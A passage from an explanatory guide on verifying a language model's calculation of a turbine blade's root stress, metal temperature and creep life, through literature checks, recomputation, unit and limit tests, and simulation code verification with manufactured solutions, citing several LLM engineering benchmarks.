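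Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conjugate heat transfer study of various cooling structures and sensitivity analysis*, connect the two quantities with a simple flat-wall model. Heat passes from the film into the outer surface, through the metal and into the coolant. The same heat crosses every stage, so the temperature drop at each is proportional to its thermal resistance. These resistances are 1/h_g on the gas side, t/k in the wall and 1/h_i on the coolant side, where h_g and h_i are heat transfer coefficients, t is the wall's thickness and k is its conductivity. The gas side therefore accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + h_g/h_i + Bi) of the drop between film and coolant, where Bi = h_g t/k is the Biot number.

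Now measure temperatures as fractions of the difference between gas and coolant. The film is η below the gas, where η is the film effectiveness, and the drop from the film to the coolant is the remaining 1 − η. Adding the gas side's share of that drop gives the overall effectiveness, φ:

φ = η + (1 − η) / (1 + h_g/h_i + Bi)

If the inside of the wall receives no cooling, h_i and the fraction are both zero, and the metal is as hot as the film. For engine conditions, Liu and colleagues take h_g/h_i = 2, Bi = 0.1 and a film effectiveness of 0.40. These values give an overall effectiveness of 0.59, close to the 0.60 that DeShong and colleagues report for modern blades. The next table combines Liu and colleagues' values for h_g/h_i and Bi with the sample answer's temperatures and creep formula.

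| Film effectiveness | Overall effectiveness | Temperature of the outer metal surface | Computed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 1,253 K | 620 h |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 1,195 K | 7,760 h |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 1,138 K | 126,000 h |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 1,080 K | 2.7 million h |

The mistake might be harmless if the film effectiveness were 0.60 over the whole surface, as in the last row, because the blade would be cooler than the sample answer says. (It wouldn't last the 2.7 million hours, or about 310 years, given in that row, since something other than creep would destroy it first.) Bogard and Thole explain that for a single row of holes spaced three hole diameters apart, the average across the surface reaches only about 0.33 just behind the holes, since the jets cover about a third of the width, and falls further downstream. If 0.60 is a local value directly behind a hole, the average could be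 half that, and the blade would be much hotter than 1,190 K. The checker needs to know where on the surface the paper's 0.60 was measured before deciding whether the answer is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Even "adiabatic film effectiveness" has more than one definition. Liu and colleagues use the coolant temperature before the air enters the cooling structure, because the exit temperature is hard to measure and depends on the design. If the coolant warms from 850 K to 950 K on its way out, a value of 0.60 by Bogard and Thole's definition becomes 0.60 × (1,700 − 950) / (1,700 − 850) = 0.53 by Liu and colleagues'. Using 0.53 instead of 0.60 in their formula raises the metal temperature from 1,080 K to 1,121 K and cuts the computed life from 2.7 million hours to about 300,000.

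Readers can also misread symbols. Bogard and Thole use θ for the normalised temperature of the gas, while some other turbine papers use it for overall effectiveness.

The flat-wall formula shows the size of the problem, but it ignores heat that spreads sideways through the metal and cannot give the temperature of a particular blade. The cited paper neither supports nor refutes the sample answer's 1,190 K. DeShong and colleagues' typical overall value of 0.60 makes that temperature plausible for modern blades in general, but the claim is unresolved for this blade.

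### Comparing the source with the case

Even if the paper had reported an overall effectiveness of 0.60, the checker would still have to compare the paper's blade with the user's. It helps to list the source's and the user's conditions side by side and mark every difference, including anything that either leaves out.

For cooling, geometry is the first thing to check. According to Bogard and Thole, most film-cooling experiments used flat, stationary test plates. They list factors that affect film cooling, including the shape, angle and spacing of the holes, the curvature and roughness of the surface, the turbulence of the gas and the ratio of coolant flow to gas flow. These factors interact, so correcting for each one separately may not be enough. A result from a vane, which directs the gas but does not rotate, needs particular care when applied to a rotating blade.

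Temperature range matters because laboratories rarely reproduce engine conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that the heat of a real engine makes direct experiments difficult, so researchers test at lower temperatures and try to match ratios such as the Biot number. A paper that reports an effectiveness measured near room temperature should say which ratios it matched. If it doesn't, the value may not hold in an engine.

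For creep data, the checker should first match the exact alloy, including how the manufacturer cast and heat-treated it. The tests should cover the blade's stress and temperature. If the longest test lasted 1,000 hours, a life of 10,000 hours is an extrapolation, and the formula does not show when a different kind of damage takes over. The sample question gives a Larson–Miller parameter of 28,560 without naming an alloy, so the checker would have to ask the user where the value came from.

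The checker can correct for some differences, such as the one between the two coolant temperatures above. For others, the checker can only estimate a range for the effect and see whether the user's decision changes within it. If nobody can estimate the effect, the source leaves the claim unresolved.

### Does the rest of the literature agree?

A source can exist, contain the claim and match the case, and still be wrong or out of date. Searching for the sample answer's exact value would make this problem worse, because a search for "cooling effectiveness 0.60" favours papers that contain 0.60. It is better to search for the quantity and the conditions and write down every value found.

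Several other searches can bring out contrary results:

- Repeat the search with other names for the same thing. Film effectiveness is also called adiabatic effectiveness, and papers on overall effectiveness may only mention "metal temperature" or "conjugate heat transfer", the study of heat flow through the gas and the solid together.
- Look through later papers that cite the source, and check whether the journal has published a correction, a critical comment or a retraction.
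- Add words that authors use when results don't match, such as "discrepancy", "overpredicts" or "failure".
- Read a recent review, and if possible one by a research group that favours another explanation.

*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) shows why the choice of words and the date of a paper matter. Physicists tested six AI systems on copper-based high-temperature superconductors. These compounds conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, though still below about −140 °C, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations since the 1980s. Twelve experts chose 15 review articles, and the team built a library of 1,726 sources from these articles and the papers they cite. The experts then wrote 67 questions that require deep knowledge of the field.

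Google's NotebookLM and a system that the team built answered from this library, while GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 used the web. Without knowing which system had written each answer, the experts graded the answers from 0 to 2 for qualities such as balance, completeness and evidence. The two library-based systems scored highest overall. The web-based systems tended to mix established theories with speculation.

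Newer systems have superseded the ones the team accessed in December 2024, so the ranking is little guide to today's tools. The comparison also favoured the library, because the questions came from the experts whose reviews shaped it. But the systems had weaknesses that a human searcher can share. Their answers often didn't reflect later work that had disproved a hypothesis, and frequently left out relevant papers that used different words from the question.

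### What careful literature checking costs

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check claims against the literature. The claims came from long research reports written by language models that could search the web. The specialists labelled claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Each worked on reports in a field where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author.

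The team hid claims with known answers among the others. Some were simple statements the team had confirmed, but most were sentences to which it had added a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing qualifier or a result wrongly extended to another field. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they were confident in their work and knew that the batch contained tests. Because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, this score mainly reflects how hard the errors were to spot.

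The specialists then did three rounds of auditing. Whenever a language-model agent disagreed with the current label, they read its evidence and decided whether to change the label. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The team also compared labels from before and after the specialists saw an agent's verdict. A correct verdict led them to fix a wrong label in 22.4% of cases, while a wrong verdict led them to change a correct label in 2.8%.

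The work took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the main test set, the first round of labelling took about two-thirds of the expert time, so the audits that brought most of the improvement took relatively little. An engineer can work in the same order by first checking the claim alone, then asking a model for evidence and rereading the sources wherever the engineer and the model disagree.

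The team's checking agent reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of claims and cost about $1.16 per claim. With GPT-5, it agreed on 87.2%. Older checkers that match claims with short search excerpts agreed on at most 58.5%. These figures probably overstate the agent's accuracy, because the specialists had revised the labels after reading arguments from earlier runs of the same agent. Huang and colleagues note that such an agent can only compare a claim with existing publications and cannot run an experiment or a simulation when the literature doesn't address the claim.

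### Tracing a number to its first measurement

Agreement between ten papers means little if the number in nine of them came from the tenth. To count independent evidence, the checker has to trace each citation back to a paper that describes how the value was obtained. Recording the number, its units and its conditions at every step is worthwhile because authors often drop a qualifier or round a value when they repeat it.

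One rule of thumb, for example, is that a small reduction in temperature doubles a blade's life. Bogard and Thole write that cooling the blades and vanes of a land-based turbine by just 25 °C can double their life, but they give no reference. DeShong and colleagues quote a range of 25 to 40 °C. The two statements may have the same origin, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. When a paper gives no reference for a rule, the checker can search older reviews and textbooks for it or ask the authors.

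The rule can also be compared with a formula. In the sample answer's creep formula, life depends more strongly on temperature, doubling for roughly every 15 K of cooling. The rule may describe a different alloy, or it may cover damage such as oxidation and cracking as well as creep. Nobody can tell which without the original data, so the rule is too uncertain to support or refute the sample answer's predicted life.

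### What the literature leaves out

Some of the best evidence is not public. Engine manufacturers measure their own blade temperatures and test their own alloys, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Published values therefore come disproportionately from research rigs and simplified shapes. An outside evaluator might never find a cooling effectiveness value that an engineer at the manufacturer may be able to look up in an internal report in minutes.

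Paywalls cause a smaller version of the same problem. An abstract may mention "an effectiveness of 0.60" without the definition needed to interpret it. The full paper is often available through a library, from an author or as a free manuscript, but automated tools are usually limited to the papers they can access. In the superconductivity study, the systems that used the web had access to 765 open-access experimental papers, so part of the curated library's advantage may have come from papers behind paywalls.

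Published results also tend to be better than results overall, because a team whose new cooling design works well has more reason to write it up than one whose design disappoints. Suppose that many teams measure an overall effectiveness whose true value is 0.55, that their results are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that only teams that get more than 0.55 publish. The average published value will be about 0.59. The sample answer's formulas give a blade life of about 6,760 hours for an effectiveness of 0.59, but only 1,490 hours for the true value of 0.55. Reading more papers won't reveal the difference, because the low results are missing from all of them. Theses, government reports and failure investigations are worth searching because disappointing results are harder to leave out of them.

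Experts can also disagree after reading the same papers. In a field such as high-temperature superconductivity, an answer could present one theory as settled and cite only real, relevant and accurately quoted papers. A checker who read only those papers would find nothing wrong. The checker should therefore record the competing positions and the evidence for each, and treat the claim as unresolved if the user's decision depends on which position is right.

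The same applies when papers disagree about numbers. If published values of overall effectiveness for comparable blades ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, the computed life could be far below or far above 10,000 hours. An operator who needs 10,000 hours could not decide from those papers whether to run the blade.

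## Recomputing the equations

The literature check left the sample answer's metal temperature unresolved, because the 0.60 in the cited paper applies to the gas film, not the metal. Recomputation takes the inputs as given and checks only whether the stress, temperature and life follow from them. With three short formulas, this takes less than an hour and catches mistakes that reading papers will not, such as a wrong unit or a missing factor of two.

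### Writing the equation before rereading the answer

The checker should write down the equation from a textbook before reading the model's answer, to have something to compare it with. A checker who reads a neat derivation first can easily agree with every line, even when the first line uses the wrong formula.

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, used this order to check a set of engineering problems for testing language models. Each of their 150 templates is a short program that picks realistic values, writes a problem and computes the answer along with every intermediate quantity. Experts solved one problem from each template by hand before the review software showed them the solution. Of 504 comparable hand results, 459 matched the program's value within 1%, and experts rejected the item in 44 of the 45 mismatches. They also rejected all 20 items in which the researchers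 had planted a wrong number. In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a panel of three language models had passed. The experts could also read each template's code, so these rejections can't all be attributed to the hand calculation.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* similarly advises anyone who asks a language model a design question to keep the design code at hand and check that the model's equations are in it, because models often produce equations that don't exist. The engineer should ask for section, clause and equation numbers and a definition of every input and output. Asking about one aspect at a time, such as the shear capacity of a column, also helps. For structural analysis results, the guidance recommends references for the equations and a simplified calculation to confirm the answer.

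The Institution of Structural Engineers also advises telling the model not to calculate at all. That advice, from about mid-2025, now looks too cautious for textbook problems, since the best models solve nearly all of those in EngTrace. The advice about formulas still holds, because a real clause can be the wrong one for the structure.

For the blade, a turbine textbook takes the place of the design code. The checker should copy the conditions along with each formula:

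| Result | Equation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Root stress | σ = ½ρω²(r_t² − r_h²) | Constant cross-section and density; centrifugal load only; ω in radians per second |
| Metal temperature | T = T_gas − φ(T_gas − T_coolant) | φ is the overall cooling effectiveness, measured with the same definitions of gas and coolant temperature |
| Creep life | log₁₀ t = P/T − C | T in kelvin and t in hours; P, the Larson–Miller parameter, and C come from the same creep data; steady stress and temperature |

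### Checking units and limits

In the stress formula, density times angular speed squared times radius squared has the units kg/m³ × 1/s² × m², or kg/(m·s²), which is the pascal. Checking the units reveals a speed left in revolutions per minute, because the minutes don't cancel, but not a speed in revolutions per second, because revolutions and radians both count as pure numbers. Using 200 revolutions per second instead of 1,256.6 radians per second gives 6.9 MPa, which is too low by a factor of (2π)², or about 39.

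The Larson–Miller formula needs more care because its constant works only with particular units. With C = 20, the time is in hours. A checker who assumed seconds would read the sample answer's 10,000 as less than three hours. The temperature must be in kelvin, although Celsius works in the cooling formula, which uses only temperature differences. A checker who used Celsius throughout would correctly find a metal temperature of 917 °C, but putting that number into the Larson–Miller formula would give a life of about 140 billion hours.

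Converting everything to SI units can itself cause an error. In an example from Gull and colleagues, the model Qwen3-235B had to calculate the viscosity of a gas from a formula whose constant is meant for grams per mole and ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The model used kilograms and metres instead. The division it wrote down gives about 7 × 10¹³ Pa·s, an absurd value for a gas, but the model reported 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, which looks reasonable and is about three times the correct value. A checker who looked only at the size of the result could easily have accepted it, but repeating the division would have exposed the problem.

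A limiting case tests a formula at an extreme input where the answer is obvious. If the blade stops turning or shrinks to nothing, the root stress must be zero. The metal must be at the gas temperature if the cooling effectiveness is 0, and at the coolant temperature if it is 1. Suppose a model reverses the cooling formula and adds 60% of the temperature difference to the coolant temperature. It gets 850 + 0.60 × 850 = 1,360 K, which looks plausible because it lies between the coolant and gas temperatures. But at an effectiveness of 1, the reversed formula gives the gas temperature instead of the coolant temperature, so it must be wrong.

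A wrong formula can pass a check that uses only easy limits. The expression ½ρω²(r_t − r_h)² has the right units and correctly gives zero stress for a stationary blade or a blade of zero length. But for the sample blade it gives 25 MPa, about a tenth of the correct stress, because it uses distance from the hub instead of distance from the axis. Testing the formula on a short blade on a large disc reveals the mistake. All of the blade's metal is at nearly the same radius, so doubling its length should double the stress, but the wrong formula quadruples it.

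### Estimating the size of the result

The checker can estimate the stress without the formula. The blade is 6 cm long and its density is 8,700 kg/m³, so each square metre of root would carry about 500 kg of metal. The middle of the blade is 0.33 m from the axis, where the acceleration is about 500,000 m/s². Multiplying the mass per square metre by this acceleration gives about 250 MPa, close to the sample answer's 272 MPa.

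The next table shows how several mistakes would affect the sample answer.

| Mistake | Result | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 rpm used as 12,000 radians per second | 24,800 MPa | Units or magnitude |
| Revolutions per second used as radians per second | 6.9 MPa | Magnitude |
| Factor of ½ left out | 544 MPa | The estimate above, or a second calculation |
| Cooling formula reversed | 1,360 K and a life of 10 hours | A limiting case; the life is also implausibly short |
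| Celsius in the Larson–Miller formula | 140 billion hours | Magnitude |
| Tapered blade treated as having a constant cross-section | 272 MPa instead of 202 MPa | Comparing the formula's conditions with the drawing |

A stress of 24,800 MPa is about 130 times the centrifugal stress in Seitzman's example of a tapered blade, and 140 billion hours is about 16 million years. A reader who considers the size of these numbers will reject them.

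The last mistake is different because both values are plausible. If the cross-section falls linearly to half its root value at the tip, there is less metal far from the axis, and the root stress becomes

σ = ρω²L(¾r_h + ⅓L) ≈ 202 MPa

where L is the blade's length, 0.06 m. The constant-section formula overstates the stress in this tapered blade by 35%. That error is on the safe side, but applying the tapered formula to a blade of constant section would understate its stress by 26% and lead to a creep life that is too long. Seitzman's example, at about 190 MPa, is close enough to both values that comparing them with it would not reveal either mistake.

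### Computing in code and by a second route

A few lines of Python reproduce the sample answer:

```python
from math import pi

rho, r_hub, r_tip = 8700, 0.30, 0.36      # kg/m3, m, m
omega = 12000 * 2 * pi / 60               # rad/s
stress = rho * omega**2 * (r_tip**2 - r_hub**2) / 2

T_gas, T_coolant, phi = 1700, 850, 0.60   # K, K, no unit
T_metal = T_gas - phi * (T_gas - T_coolant)

life = 10 ** (28560 / T_metal - 20)       # hours
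print(stress / 1e6, T_metal, life)        # MPa, K, hours
```

Apart from extra decimals, the program prints 272.0 MPa, 1,190 K and 10,000 hours. It also keeps full precision between steps. Rounding the temperature to 1,200 K before the last step would reduce the calculated life to 6,310 hours. Even a half-kelvin change in temperature alters the life by about 2%, so 10,000 hours is less exact than it looks.

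If the formula is wrong, the program repeats the mistake, so the checker needs a second method that avoids the doubtful step. For the stress, one can cut the blade into six 1 cm slices and add up the forces. The middles of the slices lie at 0.305, 0.315 and so on up to 0.355 m from the axis, which add up to 1.98 m. The stress is then 8,700 × 0.01 × 1.98 × 1,256.6² ≈ 272 MPa. This calculation doesn't use the finished formula, so it would expose a missing ½. It also works for other shapes. For the tapered blade, multiplying each slice's contribution by the ratio of its cross-section to the root's gives 202 MPa.

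The temperature can also be calculated as a weighted average, 40% of the gas temperature plus 60% of the coolant temperature, which gives 680 + 510 = 1,190 K. The life is harder to check, because rearranging the same formula to get 28,560/24 = 1,190 K tests the arithmetic but not the Larson–Miller method. Once the user has named the alloy, a better test would be to read the rupture time directly from creep tests at about this stress and temperature.

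Comparing intermediate values also helps locate mistakes. If the model's answer for the life differs from the checker's, but both have the same speed (1,256.6 radians per second), stress (272 MPa) and temperature (1,190 K), the mistake must be in the last step or in the creep data.

### Right answers with wrong steps

EngTrace automates the comparison of intermediate values. Because each template computes every quantity, the grading program searches a model's answer for each one and counts it as found if a value lies within 0.5% of it. Another language model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, assesses the quantities that the program cannot find. The program also recomputes any arithmetic it can read, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro then checks for errors in the steps that this recomputation did not flag.

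Gull and colleagues gave eleven models 15 problems from each template. The top five scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on their final answers, so the answers alone hardly separated them. The working differed more, with the arithmetic check flagging at least one calculation in 0.6% of the correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. A model that shows more arithmetic gives the program more to flag, so these percentages are not error rates. An expert decided on 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real slips, a precision of 0.905.

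The language model's judgements of steps were much less reliable. In a separate study, three experts labelled every step of 300 answers from five other models. The experts confirmed 64% of the errors that the judge flagged across all steps, but only 7 of 15 (47%) in answers with a correct result. With so few flags, the true figure could easily be 30% or 65%. Errors are also rarer in correct answers, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. The arithmetic check and the judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts marked in correct answers.

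Misstated rules were even harder to catch. The researchers changed the wording of a rule, criterion or formula in 60 correct answers without changing any numbers. The numerical checks caught none of these changes, and the four language models used as judges flagged at most about a third of them as errors. For example, a blade calculation could include the false statement that a thicker blade has a lower root stress but still give the correct result of 272 MPa, and a program that only compared numbers would pass it.

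*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) scored results and reasoning separately on 420 problems about hypersonic flight, which is flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. The problems come from a graduate textbook, and an engineer can solve them with formulas, without a simulation. A result counted as right if it was within 10% of the reference value. Gemini 3 Pro graded the reasoning on eight points that a senior engineer might check in a junior colleague's work: formula, inputs, units, arithmetic, plausibility, assumptions, interpretation and presentation. Reasoning that scored below 70 out of 100 counted as weak.

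| Model | Right results, share of scored problems | Right result with weak reasoning, share of scored problems | Share of right results with weak reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 12.6% | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 76.4% | 14.3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.7% | 13.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 11.9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 14.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.8% | 9.5% | 40% |

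These shares are rough, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. The scoring rule can also rate an answer too low or too high. Full marks for formula, inputs, units and arithmetic add up to 65 points, so a correct but very terse solution counts as weak. The formula is worth 20 points, so a solution with the wrong formula and full marks for everything else scores 80 and counts as sound. On a sample of 62 answers, the judge's scores matched a human expert's fairly well but were slightly too high for arithmetic and plausibility.

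In one case, GPT-5.2 had to prove that certain force coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds. It reached the required conclusion using a theory that holds at moderate supersonic speeds but breaks down at hypersonic ones. The algebra was competent, and someone who compared only the conclusions would have marked the answer correct.

Zheng and colleagues also let two models run their arithmetic through Python. The models' overall reasoning scores rose by only 2.1 and 2.7 points, and their scores for choosing the right formula didn't change. A one-page formula sheet helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more, by 5.0 points. In EngTrace, by contrast, experts attributed most of the wrong answers they read to calculation slips, although conceptual errors were more common on the harder problems. The checker should therefore spend more time on the choice of formula when the question is more specialised.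 GPT-5.2 scored 93 on the widely taught Newtonian theory of hypersonic flow but only 12 on the niche topic of viscous interaction, though that second score comes from at most 30 problems.

### Letting a solver do the arithmetic

Some equations have no solution formula. For example, the friction factor for turbulent flow in a pipe appears on both sides of its equation, once inside a logarithm. A program has to solve such equations by starting from a guess and improving it step by step, often with the Newton–Raphson method, which uses the slope of the function to choose the next guess.

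Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, compared two ways of using six language models on 100 such problems from seven fields. In the first, the models gave the number directly. In the second, they supplied the equation and a starting guess, and a Newton–Raphson program solved the equation. The mean relative error was between 0.765 and 1.262 for direct answers, depending on the model, and between 0.225 and 0.301 with the solver. (The 1.262 figure comes from the abstract; the results table gives 1.237.) An error of 0.765 means the answers were off by 76.5% of the correct value on average.

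Most of this improvement comes from 16 electronics problems, where the average error fell from 5.1 for direct answers to 0.35 with the solver. For the other 84 problems, the average error calculated from each field's results fell only from about 0.28 to 0.24. In thermodynamics the solver made no difference, because some models set up the gas equation wrongly or started from an unsuitable guess.

The electronics result looks odd. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute it to the exponential in the equation for a diode (a component that passes current in one direction), which turns a small error in voltage into a large error in current. But in their sample problem the unknown is the voltage. With a 5-volt source, the solution is about 0.696 V, and the usual rule of thumb, 0.7 V, is within 1% of it. Sensitivity to voltage therefore cannot explain answers that are off by an average of five times the correct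 voltage. A few answers in the wrong unit or faulty reference values could produce such an average, but they consider neither possibility.

Two other choices affect the comparison. The prompt for direct answers told the models to give the number straight away, so most of them probably wrote little or no working. The solver stopped when it came within 0.0001 of the known answer. An engineer wouldn't have that answer, so they would have to stop when the guesses no longer changed, and could settle on a solution with no physical meaning, such as a negative gas volume.

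EngTrace suggests that models do much better when they can show their working. Gull and colleagues offered two models a Python interpreter. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on 66% of the problems and GPT-5.4 mini on 18%, but neither model's accuracy changed by more than 5 percentage points. One EngTrace template uses the same gas equation as the thermodynamics problems in the solver study, and many of the wrong answers to that template's problems were within 5% of the correct value.

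The solver method is still useful to a checker because it leaves an equation to inspect, and the remaining error of more than 20% makes that inspection necessary. After inspecting the equation, the checker can easily test a proposed solution by substituting it back in. For the diode, 0.7 V implies a current of 4.3 mA through the resistor and 4.9 mA through the diode. These currents must be equal, so 0.7 V is close but not exact.

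### Correct arithmetic, unsafe answer

Recomputation reproduces every number in the sample answer. Two routes each give a stress of 272 MPa and a temperature of 1,190 K, and the life is 10,000 hours. This doesn't show that the blade can safely run that long, because a second engineer given the same 0.60 and the same Larson–Miller parameter would get the same life even if either input were wrong. The calculation also uses one temperature for the whole blade, although a real blade's temperature varies across the blade and through its wall.

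The checker can, however, start from the required life and solve for temperature to find out how accurate the inputs need to be. An operator who needs 5,000 hours, for example, has to keep the metal below 28,560 / (20 + log₁₀ 5,000) = 1,205 K, which is 15 K above the sample answer's temperature. To judge whether the blade will last that long, this operator therefore needs a simulation or measurement that gives the metal temperature to within about 15 K.

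## Building a simulation to test the answer

The literature check and the recomputation neither confirmed nor ruled out the metal temperature of 1,190 K in the constructed sample answer. An operator who needs the blade to last 5,000 hours has to know that temperature to within about 15 K. A simulation can provide a second value without relying on a quoted effectiveness, because it calculates how much heat flows from the gas into the metal and from the metal into the coolant.

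### When it is worth the effort

A simulation usually takes longer than the earlier checks, so it suits important claims that can't be settled with papers and hand calculations. The result must also be able to change the decision. If the operator plans to scrap the blade after a 100-hour test, an error of 15 K makes no difference. The simulation also needs reliable inputs. If nobody knows how much coolant flows through the blade, a detailed cooling simulation will produce a temperature that looks precise but is based on a guess about the flow.

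The cheapest useful model is the simplest one that contains the effect in doubt.

| Model | What it includes | What the checker must supply | What it can contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional wall | Heat flow straight through the wall | Thickness, conductivity and a heat transfer coefficient for each side | One temperature for the whole wall |
| Two-dimensional section | Sideways heat flow as well, for example between cooling passages | A drawing of the section and coefficients along every surface | The claim that the section has no hot spot |
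| Flow and metal together (conjugate heat transfer) | Gas, coolant and metal | Full geometry, flow rates, inlet temperatures and a turbulence model | The coefficients that the simpler models take as given |

A model with a single temperature for the whole blade can't test the sample answer, because the answer makes the same simplification. A one-dimensional model of the blade wall, however, has a hot side and a cool side, and takes only minutes to calculate. A two-dimensional section might take roughly a day, and a simulation of the flow and metal together could take weeks.

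If the wall model's result differs from the claimed value by far more than the omitted effects could explain, the checker can stop. Otherwise, the checker should work out whether those effects would raise or lower the result, and build the next model only if they could change the conclusion.

### What to decide before the first run

Before running anything, the checker should write down the expected result and how large a difference would count as a failure. For the blade, the temperature should be taken at the root, because the answer combines the root temperature with the root stress. The checker should also choose beforehand between the average through the wall and the hottest value, which can differ by tens of kelvin. A checker who chooses after seeing the results can easily pick the one that agrees with the answer.

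A suitable rule for this operator would be that the claim fails if the hottest metal at the root exceeds 1,205 K by more than the simulation's error. That is the temperature at which the sample answer's creep formula gives 5,000 hours.

The simulation's inputs should come from outside the answer, such as the drawing, the alloy's data sheet, flow measurements or published heat transfer formulas. If a coefficient is missing and the checker adjusts it until the simulation gives 1,190 K, the simulation will match the answer even if the answer is wrong. Asking the same language model for the coefficient is only slightly better, since it may give a value that fits its earlier answer. Some shared inputs are unavoidable. The gas and coolant temperatures come from the user's question, so a mistake in either would affect both the answer and the simulation.

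### The blade wall in one dimension

The wall model uses the three thermal resistances from Liu and colleagues' flat-wall formula, one each for the gas side, the metal and the coolant side. The total temperature difference is divided among them. A heat transfer coefficient is the heat flow per square metre of surface for each kelvin of difference between the surface and the fluid.

Dividing the total temperature difference by the sum of the resistances gives the heat flux q, with h_g, h_i, t and k as in that formula:

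q = (T_gas − T_coolant) / (1/h_g + t/k + 1/h_i)

In this illustration, the heat transfer coefficients are 3,000 W/m²K outside and 4,500 W/m²K inside, and the wall is 1.5 mm thick with a thermal conductivity of 25 W/mK. The gas and coolant temperatures, 1,700 K and 850 K, come from the question.

| Stage | Resistance, m²K/W | Temperature drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gas to outer surface | 1/3,000 = 0.000333 | 460 K |
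| Through the wall | 0.0015/25 = 0.000060 | 83 K |
| Inner surface to coolant | 1/4,500 = 0.000222 | 307 K |
| Total | 0.000616 | 850 K |

The flux is about 1.38 MW/m². Putting the resulting temperatures into the sample answer's creep formula gives very different lives:

| Place | Temperature | Computed life |
|---|---|---|
| Outer surface | 1,240 K | 1,090 h |
| Average through the wall | 1,198 K | 6,820 h |
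| Inner surface | 1,157 K | 48,700 h |

The answer's temperature of 1,190 K is 8 K below the average but 50 K below the outer surface temperature. Under the rule above, the claim fails by 35 K. A checker who compared averages would have passed it, because the average of 1,198 K is below the limit of 1,205 K.

The 1,090 hours is a warning rather than a prediction of how long the whole wall will last. As the hot outer metal creeps, it sheds load to the cooler metal beneath, which slows the damage. But the uneven temperature also adds stresses that this calculation leaves out. Predicting the wall's life would take a finite element analysis that includes creep.

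The wall model also assumes that gas at the full 1,700 K touches the surface. A cooling film with an effectiveness of only about 0.13 would bring the outer surface back down to 1,190 K, while a gas-side coefficient 10% higher would heat it by another 20 K. The model's result therefore conflicts with the answer only where the film doesn't reach. The checker next asks the user whether the blade has film-cooling holes near the root, which takes far less work than a more detailed simulation.

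### Checking that the program solves its equations

A calculator is enough for the wall, but a two-dimensional section requires a program, which may contain mistakes. Roy ranks the possible tests in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*. The weakest test is to ask an expert whether the output looks right. A better one is to compare the output with an exact solution, and a still better one is to check that the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer. The strictest is to check that the error shrinks at the rate predicted by theory.

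The checker can test the two-dimensional program on a flat wall, which has an exact solution. With the same inputs, the program should return 1,239.7 K at the outer surface and 1,156.9 K at the inner surface. This test catches errors such as conductivity in the wrong units or gas and coolant conditions on the wrong sides.

However, a flat wall is too easy a test because the temperature in it falls in a straight line. Roy describes the same weakness in a standard flow problem in which one plate slides past another. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the term for friction within the fluid, which depends on the curvature of the velocity profile, is zero everywhere. A program could therefore pass the test even if it calculated that term incorrectly.

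The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by working backwards. The checker invents a temperature profile, calculates the heat source that would produce it, adds that source to the program, and compares the program's output with the invented profile. The profile needn't be realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roy recommends smooth functions whose derivatives aren't zero.

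For the blade wall, one could choose

T(x) = 1,150 + 90e^(−x/t)

where x is the distance from the outer surface. For steady conduction with a heat source s, the equation is k·d²T/dx² + s = 0. Inserting the profile gives s = −10⁹e^(−x/t) W/m³, which removes a gigawatt per cubic metre at the outer surface. No real blade contains anything like that, but the program can handle it. To match the profile at the two surfaces, the gas has to be at 1,740 K and the coolant at about 1,060 K.

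Suppose a program contains a mistake at the surfaces. It sets the heat entering from the gas equal to the heat conducted between the first two mesh points, and does the equivalent on the coolant side. This ignores any source in the half-cell next to each surface. The next table compares this program with a correct second-order one, whose error should fall to a quarter each time the mesh spacing halves.

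| Program | Error in the flat-wall test | Manufactured test, 4 cells | Manufactured test, 8 cells | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | 1.01 K too cold | 0.25 K too cold | 2.0 |
| With the mistake | none | 35.9 K too hot | 18.2 K too hot | 1.0 |

The errors are those at the outer surface. The observed order p comes from the errors on the two meshes and the refinement ratio r, which is 2 here:

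p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln r

Both programs pass the flat-wall test on any mesh. In the manufactured test, the faulty program's error still shrinks as the mesh is refined, but its order is 1 instead of 2, which shows the mistake. A checker who looked only for a smaller error might accept the program.

*Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) reports a similar result for an electromagnetics program with four deliberate coding errors. With one of these errors, the solution still converged, but only at first order, and the slow rate revealed the error.

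*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, says the procedure can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Roy points out that it generally misses mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. In 2004, he also described its use at boundaries between materials as an open research question, which would matter for a blade with a ceramic coating.

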